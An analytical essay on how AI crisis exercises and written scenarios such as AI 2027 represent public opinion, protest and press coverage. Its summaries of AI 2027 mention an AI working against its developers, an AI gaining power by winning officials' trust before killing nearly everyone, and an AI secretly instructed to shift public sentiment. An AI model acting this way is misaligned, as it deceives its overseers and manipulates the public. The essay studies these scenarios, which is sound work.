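# Modelling public opinion, protest and media coverage in scenarios of sudden AI capability gains

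## What these scenarios are and why the public appears in them

A sudden capability gain is a jump in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do over weeks or months, too fast for legislatures, courts, employers and other institutions to adjust as it happens. Planners work through such jumps by gathering people to play out a crisis, writing a story that dates each event, or programming a computer simulation. In each case, someone has to decide whether people would panic, carry on as normal, protest or change their vote, and whether their reaction would change what a president or chief executive does next.

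In these scenarios, capabilities often jump because AI speeds up AI research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of a race between American and Chinese developers, expresses this effect as a "progress multiplier". With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. *AI 2027* uses a multiplier of 100 as an illustration. If human researchers alone would halve the cost of training a given class of model every year, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days. Five to ten years of cost reductions would then take 18 to 37 days, after which diminishing returns would end the run.

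A jump may also be sudden only for outsiders, and public opinion depends more on when people learn of a gain than on when engineers achieve it. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company keeps its strongest model private, and only a small circle of staff, a few dozen officials and many Chinese spies know what it can do. In November 2022, by contrast, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues had already been running a game that included a boom in AI products, but they admit in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025) that the real boom still surprised them at a gut level.

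### Three ways of rehearsing a jump

In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers in an unfolding fictional crisis. A facilitator runs the session and decides what follows from the players' moves. The facilitator also introduces new information during play, such as a news bulletin or a poll, which planners call an inject. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reproduces an update of this kind from the end of one game. In the update, unemployment in 2035 stands at 17.1%, people are mostly content thanks to a universal basic income and other social services, and several sources have told the New York Times that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, exists. The players were the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, so the facilitator decided how the unemployed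 felt.

Such sessions are good at revealing what officials would want to know and where they would disagree. There is some evidence that role-play also improves forecasts. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which both experts and novices predicted decisions in a conflict poorly when they only imagined themselves in another person's position. Groups that played the protagonists and interacted with one another came much closer to the real decisions. But such a conflict has only a few protagonists, and a person can play each of them. The experiments give little reason to trust a facilitator's guess about a population of hundreds of millions, most of whom never bargain with anyone about AI.

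Some formats leave the facilitator almost nothing to rule on. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, describes two-hour exercises in which ten to 16 people play the president's senior security advisers and respond to a crisis over two turns that the designers have prepared beforehand. The players can discuss the public, but their decisions in the first turn do not change how it reacts in the second.

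A written scenario is a dated narrative of a possible future that nobody plays out. Writing one forces its authors to fill in the steps. The *AI 2027* team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), by the same group, argues that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. The same test works on claims about the public. An author who writes that "people will demand a pause" has to say which people, in what month, outside which building, and what the president's staff do the next morning.

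The weakness of these scenarios is that their authors choose every outcome. *AI 2027* describes an anti-AI protest of 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026. That figure was a considered guess, but the method would also have allowed 1,000 or a million.

A computer simulation starts with a set of artificial people, each with opinions, acquaintances and a rule for reacting to events. One common rule makes a person join a protest once enough others have joined. In newer versions, a language model generates what each simulated person says or does. The researcher introduces an event, the program updates everyone step by step, and the researcher can then run it again with only one assumption changed. This is very hard to do in an exercise with officials, because they remember the first run. However, the simulation's results depend on its rules, which people also have to write.

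None of these methods produces a probability by itself. Rich Girven of RAND describes the aim of its exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". The *AI 2027* team did aim for predictive accuracy, but they called their story one of many possible futures and thought its middle part might plausibly go up to five times slower or faster.

All three methods produce counts that can be mistaken for probabilities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues set the pace of AI progress in their game faster than their own median estimates because they wanted players to experience rapid progress. How often a jump occurs across their games therefore mainly reflects that choice, even though the faster pace turned out to be more accurate. If 300 of 1,000 simulated runs end in mass protest, the 30% applies only to artificial people under those rules, and a small change to the rules may double it.

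Sets of written scenarios mislead in a different way. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, presents five futures, from a new slump in AI to an explosion of machine intelligence. CFG chose them partly because they were diverse and thought-provoking, so each does not necessarily have a one-in-five chance of happening. The scenarios in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* can overlap, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%.

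When a scenario comes with a probability, the figure is a separate judgement about the world, so finding the story vivid is no reason to raise it. *AI 2040* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, recommends a plan under which the United States and China hold back superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. According to Timewell, a company that published an explainer on the scenario, the authors give the plan a 3 to 15% chance of happening and an all-out race a 25 to 50% chance.

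### From a role-play in 2017 to *AI 2040*

These scenarios have a short history. In July 2017 two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) tried a role-play about the future of AI which, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, "did not end well". From 2018 Avin and others developed it into a free-form game for larger groups, then gave it fixed roles, rules and the name Intelligence Rising. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for *AI 2027*, which appeared in April 2025. That spring RAND began four runs of an exercise about rogue AI agents. Girven later counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published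 its plan for 2040, "a recommendation, not a prediction". These scenarios and exercises borrow from each other. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the group's current exercise opens in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, which itself grew partly out of earlier exercises. If the exercise and the story agree about how the public behaves, they may therefore not be independent evidence.

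### Why the public, and which public

Some designers leave the public out almost entirely, and their best reason is speed. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that in the story AI becomes so important that "everything else just sort of gets steamrolled by it". A jump in capability that takes only weeks and happens inside a company gives outsiders little time to object. Avin and colleagues built their game around powerful actors and list this focus among its shortcomings.

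In two of the four sessions that Smith and colleagues report, the officials taking part chose to discuss how the public would respond, though nobody had assigned them the question. At first they wanted to prevent a panic that might upset their plans. Once they learned that rogue AI agents were behind the attack, they also wondered what people might do to protect themselves. Two sessions out of four is thin evidence that officials find the public hard to ignore, and the question did not become an issue for the other two groups even in a simulated national emergency.

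The public can also matter without protesting. The UK government counts public trust among the critical uncertainties about how widely people will use AI, and distrust can slow adoption. Some plans also need political support to work. A reader who commented on the announcement of the AI Futures Project's plan complained that its political assumptions were not explicit. The reader argued that if AI became the most pressing issue in an election, candidates would try to outdo one another with simple and drastic proposals, and a state takeover of the AI companies would beat a treaty with China. That may be wrong about American politics, but it shows that the argument from speed covers only a jump that stays secret or is over quickly, because a plan that lasts until 2040 has to survive several elections.

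"The public" is a loose term for at least four things. Mass opinion is what the population as a whole thinks, so far as surveys can measure it. Organised movements have members, money and aims, and can call a demonstration or lobby a minister. The press is the reporters and editors who choose what everyone else hears about. Voters act on fixed dates, on many issues at once, and only through the candidates on offer. These four can easily differ. The 10,000 protesters in *AI 2027* would be about three in every 100,000 Americans, which is enough to show that a movement exists but is almost no evidence of what the rest of the country thinks. A large majority may also disapprove of AI for years without anybody organising a march.

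Mass opinion includes both attitudes and salience. An attitude is what a person thinks of AI, or of a policy on it, when asked. Salience is how much the issue matters to that person compared with other issues. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire calls AI deeply unpopular but notes that it did not appear on Gallup's latest list of the issues most important to American voters. He nevertheless expects AI policy to be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election. This is a forecast about salience, so it could come true even if attitudes did not change.

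### From event to decision

A simple model of public pressure has five stages: event, news, opinion, protest, decision. Something happens or comes to light, and the press reports it. The reports change what people think about the issue or how important they consider it. Some of those who now care enough protest, and their pressure reaches someone with the power to act, such as a minister, a legislature or a company's board.

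The following invented event will serve as the running example. A leading AI company discloses that one of its systems can do most remote office work, from bookkeeping to answering customers. The company has known this for three months. It has not yet started selling the system, nobody has lost a job to it, and outsiders have not been able to check the claim.

Journalists could lead with the capability or with the three months of silence, and the choice matters because each suggests a different narrative about the same facts. A narrative here is a shared account of what happened, who is to blame and what should be done. People who believe the company hid something will want a duty to disclose. Disclosure rules won't satisfy people who believe machines will take office jobs, because they want protection from layoffs. Others may decide that the whole thing is a sales pitch and see nothing to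 protest about.

The disclosure may or may not be a warning shot, which is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that many people take as evidence of worse to come. Nobody has been harmed, but an incident can be a warning shot without causing harm, and harm alone does not make it one. The exercise that Smith and colleagues describe opens with a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and in the first turn nobody knows who did it. As long as the public blames a foreign government, the attack does not count as a warning shot about AI that acts on its own.

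Each stage can fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps after the hypothetical disclosure has a 70% chance of happening if the previous one has happened. The chance of reaching a decision by this route is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, so a written scenario can be unlikely as a whole even if every step looks likely. The overall chance of a decision also includes shorter routes. A minister may act on the morning's headlines before any pollster has asked a question, or a board may postpone the product because it expects a protest that never takes place. Protest also generates news coverage, which starts the cycle again.

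The stages also take different lengths of time. Headlines appear within hours and polls usually within days, while a movement may take months to organise and a legislature even longer to act. Which stages an exercise can include depends on how much time it covers. According to CSER, one round of Intelligence Rising represents two years, long enough to cover everything from the disclosure to a new law. The two turns of RAND's rogue-agent exercise are a week apart, so the game could end before the first good poll was published.

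## How tabletop exercises represent the public

Even when an exercise is long enough to include a protest, someone has to decide whether one happens. Designers have handled this in four ways: giving a player the role of the public, representing the public with a score that rises and falls with events, having the facilitator announce how people react, or leaving the public out to see whether the players bring it up. One exercise can combine several of these. The choice limits what the public can do during play, because a player can turn down a deal or call a strike, whereas a score can only go up or down.

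### A seat at the table

One of about a dozen roles in the AI Futures Project's exercise has been "the public/press". In one session, Steven Adler played the AI system, alongside players representing the US president, the chief of staff and "the AI safety ecosystem, but embodied in a single person". A facilitator from the *AI 2027* team led 30-minute rounds, each covering a few months, in which AI improved at the same pace as in the written story.

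Having a player represent the public takes almost no preparation, because the player decides how people feel about each development and what they do next. Since the public can make moves, it can affect nearly anything the other players control. It can threaten to vote the president out, side with a whistleblower or offer a company goodwill in return for a delay. The other players are also unlikely to forget the public when someone in the room speaks for it.

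Giving the public a seat in the exercise means that one player negotiates for a whole population. A real public can split 55 to 45 on a question, and most of it may not be thinking about the question at all. It is hard for one person to act out a split, and even harder for someone who has chosen to spend an afternoon thinking about AI to act out indifference. With 12 roles and 30-minute rounds, an equal share of talking time is two and a half minutes each, so the public gets as much of the discussion as the chief of staff. The public may also become decisive or irrelevant because its player is eloquent or shy, rather than because anyone has considered how much public pressure really matters.

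When one person plays both the public and the press, the exercise also tends to miss cases where the two react differently. Suppose a company discloses, three months late, that its system can do most remote office work. Reporters could treat this as a scandal or as a routine product announcement, and readers could be angry or unmoved. A player who writes the headline and then reacts to it will tend to produce only scandal with anger or routine coverage with calm. The other two combinations matter just as much to a planner. A scandal that readers don't care about puts little pressure on a president, and anger without coverage, say among bookkeepers who have heard rumours at work, can take a president by surprise.

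The person playing the public also hears things that no newspaper has printed. If the chief executive and the president argue in front of them about whether to disclose something, they already know there is something to disclose. Using two players would solve most of this. One would play the press, and the other would play the public, waiting outside during the negotiations and learning only what the press player publishes.

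Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes an adaptation of the same exercise that had roles for activists as well as the media. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw and played four rounds in three hours. Other roles covered governments, AI labs, farming and alternative-protein companies, and funders. Sentient Futures, which works for the welfare of all sentient beings, matched the roles to what the players already knew. The scenario began in January 2029, with China introducing an AI-run system for raising caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa.

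Mass mobilisation went badly. Advocates launched huge campaigns against the Chinese system in several African regions, but these barely affected consumers, who cared more about price and availability. In the United States, some groups lost their tax-exempt status or had it frozen after farming lobbyists complained about the groups' effect on the economy. As the risk of war grew, governments worried about public unrest, and animal welfare became a lower priority for them. One frustrated donor tried to assassinate the president, and the media and parts of the public treated the attacker as an anti-hero.

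In the game's most instructive episode, animal-rights advocates persuaded vegan employees of a large AI company to strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike succeeded for a short time. Then the labs achieved AGI, which made the strikers replaceable, and the US government ordered their dismissal. Even if the rest of the game was unrealistic, the reasoning behind this episode is useful. Strikers have power because their employer cannot easily do without them, and a sudden capability gain could remove that power within weeks, though voters would not lose their leverage in the same way.

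Sentient Futures also concludes that public pressure lacked time to mature, but the exercise's format may explain much of that result. Four rounds in three hours leave about 45 minutes a round. A president can ban a product with one sentence, as the American team did with meat grown from cells, while activists have to invent a coalition, a message and a plan. One player admitted that the animal organisations had been woefully underprepared. This format favours players whose moves take effect as soon as they announce them, so it would probably make movements look weak even if they were strong in reality. The listed roles also include no shoppers, so the failure of the African campaigns reflects what someone at the table believed shoppers would do.

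RAND has also run a series of exercises in which players took the roles of business and civil society leaders and dealt with problems caused by AI, according to Society Speaks' discussion page *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026). In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, RAND researchers Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) combine observations from five exercises with interviews and a literature review. They want employers, unions, charities, professional bodies and community organisations to plan for workers who have to change jobs, help communities withstand shocks from AI, and give people credible information about its risks and benefits.

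These organisations stand between the government and the population, and a single "public/press" player leaves them out. A union can tell a minister what its members will not accept, and tell its members what the minister has offered. In a game, the deal is done once the union's leader agrees to a retraining scheme, but real members may vote it down. Cibralic and colleagues also ask how such organisations can help manage the risks of AI. Someone modelling protest needs to know what the organisations would do if they thought the government was the problem, in which case a union might organise a strike.

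### A score that moves

The rules of Intelligence Rising, the role-playing game from Cambridge and Oxford, list no score for public opinion. The closest is a score for global stability, which also measures many other things. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game usually has four teams, which represent governments and technology companies, and takes four to five hours. According to the slides that explain the rules to players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, each team has hard power, soft power, cyber power and a budget. All teams share the stability score, and everyone loses if it reaches zero.

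The public appears mainly as a target for teams to influence. Players can spend soft power to shape narratives, attract talent, influence world events or develop legislation. A team that develops a capability called "Automated Propaganda" gains a point of soft power. Each team takes two actions per round, at least one of them openly, and the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice to decide whether they succeed. Each five or six counts as a success. If, for illustration, an extra point of soft power added one die and a single success was enough, automated propaganda would raise a team's chance of winning people over from 56% with two dice to 70% with three. Unless the facilitator intervened, the chance would be the same whatever the team wanted people to believe.

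Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe global stability falling during play from seven out of ten to two or three. The game's forerunner had a similar number called "world chaos", which Avin and colleagues describe as a catch-all for the harmful side effects of AI, including the danger that hype would distract governments from inequality or climate change. Public enthusiasm for AI could therefore raise world chaos in that game.

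A score has several advantages for the facilitator. No one has to play the public, the score carries over from one round to the next, and it reminds players that their choices have side effects. The players' moves push it up or down, and the facilitator decides how those moves turn out. Players have a reason to care about the score because it can end the game for everybody.

The same global stability score can describe very different situations. It might be three because of a general strike in the United States or because of a cyberwar that doesn't interest the public. A president would need to respond to these differently, perhaps by making concessions at home to end the strike or negotiating abroad to end the cyberwar. Because the teams share the score, unrest also hurts all of them. That makes sense for a war that would hurt everyone, but public anger can have a target. In the running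 example, it could easily fall on the one company that kept quiet for three months, which would please its competitors.

Giving each team its own scores comes closer to representing the public, because the public can then punish one actor and spare another. Contrary Research built a small game for a private retreat in which each of five teams has four private scores from 0 to 100. An AI game master changes the scores after every round, for example by adding 12 points or subtracting 8. No team plays the public, though the suggested moves include leaking safety concerns to a newspaper. The scores look more exact than they are, because a player who loses 8 points cannot tell why the loss was not 3 or 20.

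The most useful single improvement would probably be to track attitude and salience separately. Suppose 70% of voters disapprove of a president's AI policy. The president can wait to respond if 2% of them call AI the most important issue, but if 20% do, AI may decide an election. A single approval score would be 30 in both cases, so a player who saw only that score couldn't tell how urgent the problem was.

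### A reaction that the facilitator decides

Many of the numbers in these games depend on someone's judgement. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in the simplest tabletop exercises one facilitator decides the result of each action. More elaborate games use a matrix to structure the judgement, or a "white cell" of one or more people who only adjudicate. When no player represents the public, the facilitator uses the players' moves and a personal sense of how people behave to decide what happens, and can change anything in the scenario, including who is president.

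In Intelligence Rising, facilitators settle elections with a dice roll that takes civil unrest into account. Axios reports that who holds power in the United States tends to be among the biggest variables in the game, so elections, the voters' one formal power, affect a great deal, but voters influence them only through a weighting that the facilitator chooses. AI itself decided an American election in only a few of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, and then only late in the game. This may reflect something about voters, but it may equally reflect how facilitators weighted the dice.

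The same doubt applies to one of the game's most interesting findings. In its facilitators' experience, governments and the public were always reacting to AI that companies had already released, while the companies worked on its successor. Similarly, in the invented disclosure, people argue for three months about AI that the company has already surpassed. When rounds of the game last two years, reacting one round late may mean a delay of two years.

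For governments, this finding describes what players did. People playing presidents and ministers had the chance to look ahead and mostly failed to. Nobody played the public, so its slowness came from the facilitators' narration, and the facilitators then reported it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had an expert question the game's three senior facilitators in a structured way about almost 200 hours of play. This was a sensible way to collect what the facilitators had noticed, but as evidence about the public, their accounts of the 43 games are closer to three people's opinions than to 43 separate observations.

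The rules also cause some of the delay. Teams research basic technologies before turning them into products and capabilities, and in the game's forerunner they could do this privately. In such a game, a public that can react only to what it sees will always be behind. This is probably realistic when a company keeps its best systems to itself, but less so if employees leak information or people react to a forecast before any product exists.

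Facilitators also have to keep a session moving, and a mass protest in the second round may wreck the plot they prepared for the fourth. They may be tempted to leave the protest out, which players would find hard to notice. A facilitator can reduce this temptation by writing down beforehand what would trigger a protest or strike, for instance "if unemployment passes 12%, roll two dice for a general strike", and showing players the rule afterwards. The threshold would still be a guess, but players could challenge it.

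### No public unless the players raise it

RAND's exercises with simulated national security officials mostly rely on the players to consider the public. In the rogue-agent exercise that Smith and colleagues ran four times, the facilitator plays the national security adviser, an expert briefs the group on the attack, and the players discuss what to recommend to the president. No one plays the public, and the second turn is scripted, so what the players say about the public can affect only their recommendations.

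The designers left rioters out of the briefing to see what officials would think of on their own. If the briefing had included rioters, every group would have talked about riots. Two of the four groups did think of the public, first as a possible source of panic and then as people trying to protect themselves.

The players then disagreed about what the public should do, a dispute that a prepared script might never have produced. Some thought an attack on this scale might call for something like civil defence, in which civilians could even destroy dangerous robots and other machines. Others objected that vigilantes might wreck equipment the government needed to end the crisis. Both groups wanted a plan for talking to the public. Smith and colleagues conclude that the government needs some way to track how threatened people feel and how they are likely to respond.

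The other two groups did not discuss the public, and it is unclear why. They may have judged it unimportant, forgotten it, or run out of time in a two-hour session. Four groups are also too few to show how common such discussions would be. Even if the four were a random sample of all the groups that RAND might invite, the true share that would raise the public could lie anywhere between about 7% and 93%.

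Yet all four groups made plans that relied on the public. Every group wanted to shut down machines that the AI agents might have infected, and the attack had hit vehicles, robots, and water and power systems. Companies would have to carry out the shutdown, and people would have to put up with it. Players also asked for more detail on the social and economic side effects of such measures, which is close to asking about the public. At the end of the exercise, the facilitator asks the players to look back at their first decisions, and could also ask any group that has never mentioned the public why it hasn't.

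Other RAND exercises suggest that the public is easily left out. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) also uses a simulated meeting of security officials. In the scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and an American company claims to have it already and asks Washington for support. As in the invented disclosure, a company makes a startling claim that outsiders can't yet check. Girven lists the themes that recurred over six runs as verifying such claims, dealing with AI labs, analysing threats from AI quickly and acting under time pressure. The list does not include how voters or newspapers would react to the news.

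*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts dealt with a virus that someone had made with AI and accidentally released. The main issues in its summary are how much AI adds to biological threats, whether to restrict AI models or pursue particular attackers, when to escalate, and how to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress. The summary does not mention whether people would stay at home or accept a vaccine, an especially strange omission because the course of a pandemic depends on this.

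When RAND's exercises deal with the public, they tend to focus on what to tell it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, reports that specific, practical information for those most exposed to a threat came out of the exercises as more useful than broad warnings or silence. This is a reasonable hypothesis about crisis communication, but testing whether people act on such information would require giving it to them and observing what they do.

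### Who is in the room

In all four designs, someone in the room has to imagine how the public would respond, so it matters who is invited. Smith and colleagues report that the four rogue-agent sessions had 50 participants, of whom 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations and 17 were current or former government officials. Only the last group consisted entirely of officials.

RAND chose its participants sensibly for its purpose. It began with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, added agencies with national security responsibilities, and then followed up recommendations from people it had already invited. It names the Departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce, along with the intelligence agencies, whose staff would be called on in a cyberattack. But the list does not include the departments that deal with labour and health, and people usually recommend colleagues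 who are like themselves.

Other exercises draw participants from similar circles. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, is based on a full-day session that CIGI held in spring 2025 with the office serving Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Participants came from government, academia and business. Adler and his fellow players drew on experience in fields such as AI and national security. RAND describes its exercises as a way to prepare policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. Members of the public who have never thought about AI policy are unlikely to be invited to any of these exercises.

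The results are what one would expect from the players' backgrounds. Security specialists imagined a public that panics or acts on its own, which would make their work harder. Leaders of the animal movement imagined the campaigns, strikes, coalitions and frightened donors they deal with every day. Neither group spent much time on people who read the news, felt uneasy and went to work. The games also had different subjects, a cyberattack and chickens, so this comparison can't prove that the players' backgrounds were responsible, but it would be surprising if those backgrounds made no difference.

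The bias could run in either direction. Someone who works on AI risk may expect others to be alarmed once they learn the facts, or may expect indifference after failing for so long to interest them. An official who has dealt with emergencies may expect panic, or may remember that people mostly queued and helped their neighbours. A designer therefore can't correct for the bias by making the public's reaction stronger or weaker by a fixed amount. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recognise that both players and facilitators brought biases into their games.

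A direct test would be easy to run, because RAND kept its exercise short and free of preparation so that many different audiences could take part. Researchers could give the same cyberattack scenario to a group of security officials, a group of union organisers and a group chosen at random from the electoral roll, then compare how each group described the public. The random group would still be guessing about everyone else, but its members would at least know what they themselves would do if the government asked them to switch off their cars.

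### Finding gaps without forecasting

Designers have a good answer to much of this criticism, because they are not trying to predict how the public will react. Girven wants the exercises to identify decisions, capabilities and plans that might be needed on the way to AGI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching exercise that is also useful for exploring plausible futures. Sentient Futures says that its game was not a prediction and was only as good as the players' ability to think like their characters.

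Tabletop exercises can find gaps in government plans without accurately predicting how the public would react. If civilians might start smashing robots, an exercise can show that a government has no plan for it. The officials in the two RAND groups could not agree on what to ask of the public, and that finding about the officials would hold even if the real public stayed calm. A single session can reveal such a gap, and 100 more would add little.

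Designers can reveal a flaw in a plan by including a public reaction that is merely possible, but to show that the plan is safe they need to forecast which reactions are likely. Exercises that leave out the public tend to make plans look safe even when public disobedience would ruin them. For example, a group may come away confident in its shutdown plan because everyone assumed that people would comply.

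Designers also draw conclusions that go beyond gaps. Sentient Futures advises the animal movement to prepare for workers displaced by AGI, build relationships with AI companies and be wary of making enemies of powerful actors. This advice rests partly on how governments and the public behaved in the game, though it may still be good. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends over many runs of the same scenario to judge which policies are best. More runs will show more reliably what officials choose, but not whether the public would accept those choices, because the extra runs don't involve any more members of the public.

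A facilitator can partly avoid having to guess how the public will react by playing the second turn twice. In one version people stay off the roads as the government has asked, and in the other they drive to their relatives and smash delivery robots on the way. If the group recommends the same thing both times, its plan does not depend on which of these reactions occurs. If the recommendations differ, the officials know they have to find out which reaction is more likely before a real attack.

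## How written scenarios script the public's reaction

A facilitator can play a turn twice to see whether the public's behaviour matters. A written scenario can allow a similar comparison if it has two endings that branch from the same point. *AI 2027* has a race ending and a slowdown ending, which share the same story up to October 2027. A reader can therefore follow the same public through both endings and ask whether it made a difference in either.

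A simple way to test whether the public matters in a scenario is to remove every protest, poll and angry voter, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the people in charge would still have made the same decisions. Suppose an author continues the invented disclosure by having a crowd gather outside the company, after which the board postpones the product. The crowd affects the outcome if the directors were ready to launch until they saw it, but not if the company's lawyers had already persuaded them to delay. The test shows how much influence an author has given the public, though not whether real people would have that much.

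### From the first protest to the leak

The first protest in *AI 2027* takes place in late 2026, when 10,000 people demonstrate against AI in Washington. The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, and many people fear that the next AIs will take their own jobs. The protest has no effect on later events. In the same chapter, the Department of Defense quietly starts buying services from OpenBrain, the fictional company that leads the field.

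In July 2027 OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheap model that is better than the company's typical employee. OpenBrain's net approval is then −35%, with 25% of the public approving, 60% disapproving and 15% unsure, and by August it is falling towards −40%. These figures measure opinion of the company, and many of the same people like its products or its competitors'. Ten percent of Americans, mostly young, consider an AI a close friend.

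The White House knows that AI is deeply unpopular. It offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and then focuses on beating China. Majority disapproval gets workers some help but does not slow AI down.

The backlash starts in October 2027, when a whistleblower leaks a memo to the New York Times in which OpenBrain's own researchers warn that Agent-4, a secret AI that does most of the company's research, seems to be working against them. The article also reports that Agent-4 could automate most white-collar jobs and help make biological weapons. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots help spread the anger. Soon 20% of Americans name AI as the most important problem facing the country, which, according to a footnote in the slowdown ending, puts AI at the top of Gallup's poll for the first time. AI did not appear on the real Gallup list that McGuire consulted.

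In the story, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only 1% over the previous year and is still within its historic range. People turn on AI before mass unemployment arrives, because they already distrust the industry and then learn that it has hidden something frightening.

Congress responds with subpoenas, and many legislators call stopping AI their top priority. But according to a footnote to the February 2027 chapter, Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain. Eight months before voters get angry, this assumption has already ruled out the main way they might have influenced the company.

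The only protest that clearly changes a decision in October is by OpenBrain's own employees. The White House considers replacing the company's chief executive but backs off after they protest intensely. Their success is surprising, because by June most of them could no longer contribute anything useful. In the animal movement's wargame, by contrast, the government had striking AI workers dismissed as soon as AGI made them replaceable. OpenBrain's employees may still have power because they know its secrets and could leak more of them, but the scenario doesn't give this explanation.

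### One backlash, two votes

After the leak, the government and OpenBrain form a joint Oversight Committee, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending.

After the vote to continue, clear public opinion again has no effect. In November 2027 China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and Americans mostly support negotiating, but the president refuses because the United States is winning. By the December holidays, two months after the backlash, the country is full of "incredible optimism". The economy is growing fast, politics has become friendlier, and earlier warnings about AI seem not to have come true. People who lose their jobs in 2028 are happy to be replaced because the government, advised by AI, looks after them so well, but in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone.

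Removing the public from this ending would change almost nothing. The committee would still vote to continue, and the president would still turn China down. The AI would still gain power by winning over officials, who can trust it without voters' approval. Without the backlash, the White House might have set up the committee later or not at all. But it was already nervous about the speed of AI progress and OpenBrain's power, and the race would hardly have been slower without the committee.

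The public's effect is harder to judge in the slowdown ending. *AI 2027* attributes the vote to immense public pressure and the committee's own fears about Agent-4, but doesn't say how much each mattered. If public pressure changed one of the six votes for slowing down, the committee would have tied 5–5 without it. If it changed two, the vote would have been 6–4 against slowing down. And if the memo frightened all six members enough, the public made no difference here either. To tell these cases apart, a reader would have to know how the pressure reached particular members, for example through a call from a senator or a fear of losing the next election.

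The two endings also share the same October, including the leak, the 20% figure and the subpoenas. In this story, then, a massive backlash is not enough to make the committee slow down. Something else must differ between the two meetings, but the scenario leaves open what it is.

After the vote to slow down, the public stays angry but disagrees about what it wants. Some people want AI shut down, while others want to race faster. Activists talk about a basic income and open source. Congress passes COVID-style payments for displaced workers. This is realistic, because a government can buy off a crowd more easily when its demands are divided.

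By the Super Tuesday primaries in March 2028, AI is voters' top concern, and they mostly want it to stop. OpenBrain's net approval is around −20%, 15 points better than in July 2027. If 15% are still unsure, approval has risen from 25% to 32.5% and disapproval has fallen from 60% to 52.5%. This improvement is odd because the public is supposed to have turned increasingly against AI over the same months. The two claims need some explanation to be consistent, perhaps that people credit OpenBrain for slowing down while disliking AI more than ever.

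The vice president is trailing badly in March, leads by five points in September and wins the presidency easily in November. In between, the government releases more information and signs a treaty with China. The public favours the treaty, which makes Americans optimistic for the first time in years. The government also releases a superhuman AI with secret instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. The voters who reward the government at the election may therefore have changed their minds partly because its AI influenced them.

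The election affects what politicians say more than what they do. The vice president stops boasting about AI progress and campaigns on having prevented OpenBrain from building dangerous superintelligence. But every candidate promises some mix of beating China and staying safe, and the unelected Oversight Committee controls the AI throughout. If the public can change the ending at all, it can do so only in October 2027, more than a year before the general election.

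### Who supports a delay until 2040?

A few weeks of public anger can lead to a single committee vote, but the plan that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 requires a much more durable public reaction. The plan has to hold back superintelligence for ten years, and in its scenario the technology would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

In the plan, public opinion has little to do with how this begins. Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that several alarming AI events convince the US government that it is losing control. The president then proposes to China a joint system of regulation under which each country can inspect the other's data centres. The team spent a lot of effort on why China would agree, because China has to behave believably in the scenario, but America is wise and foresighted "by narrative fiat".

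Voters do put some pressure on politicians. According to a passage that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's announcement, both presidential candidates are repeatedly asked what they will do about AI and try out increasingly dramatic ideas. The public thus makes it politically risky to do nothing, but it does not ask for a treaty with China in particular, so the choice of that unusually complicated response depends on the president's wisdom.

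Later in the scenario, public support has two clearer sources. The first is a system of AI advisers that voters, politicians and the media use to predict the effects of policies. Alexander calls this the team's "excuse" for the political will that genius-level AI cannot supply by itself. The second is a "citizen's dividend", paid to everyone from 2033, which starts at $25,000 a year and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for extreme deflation. Kokotajlo made a similar appeal to people who want growth when he told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers".

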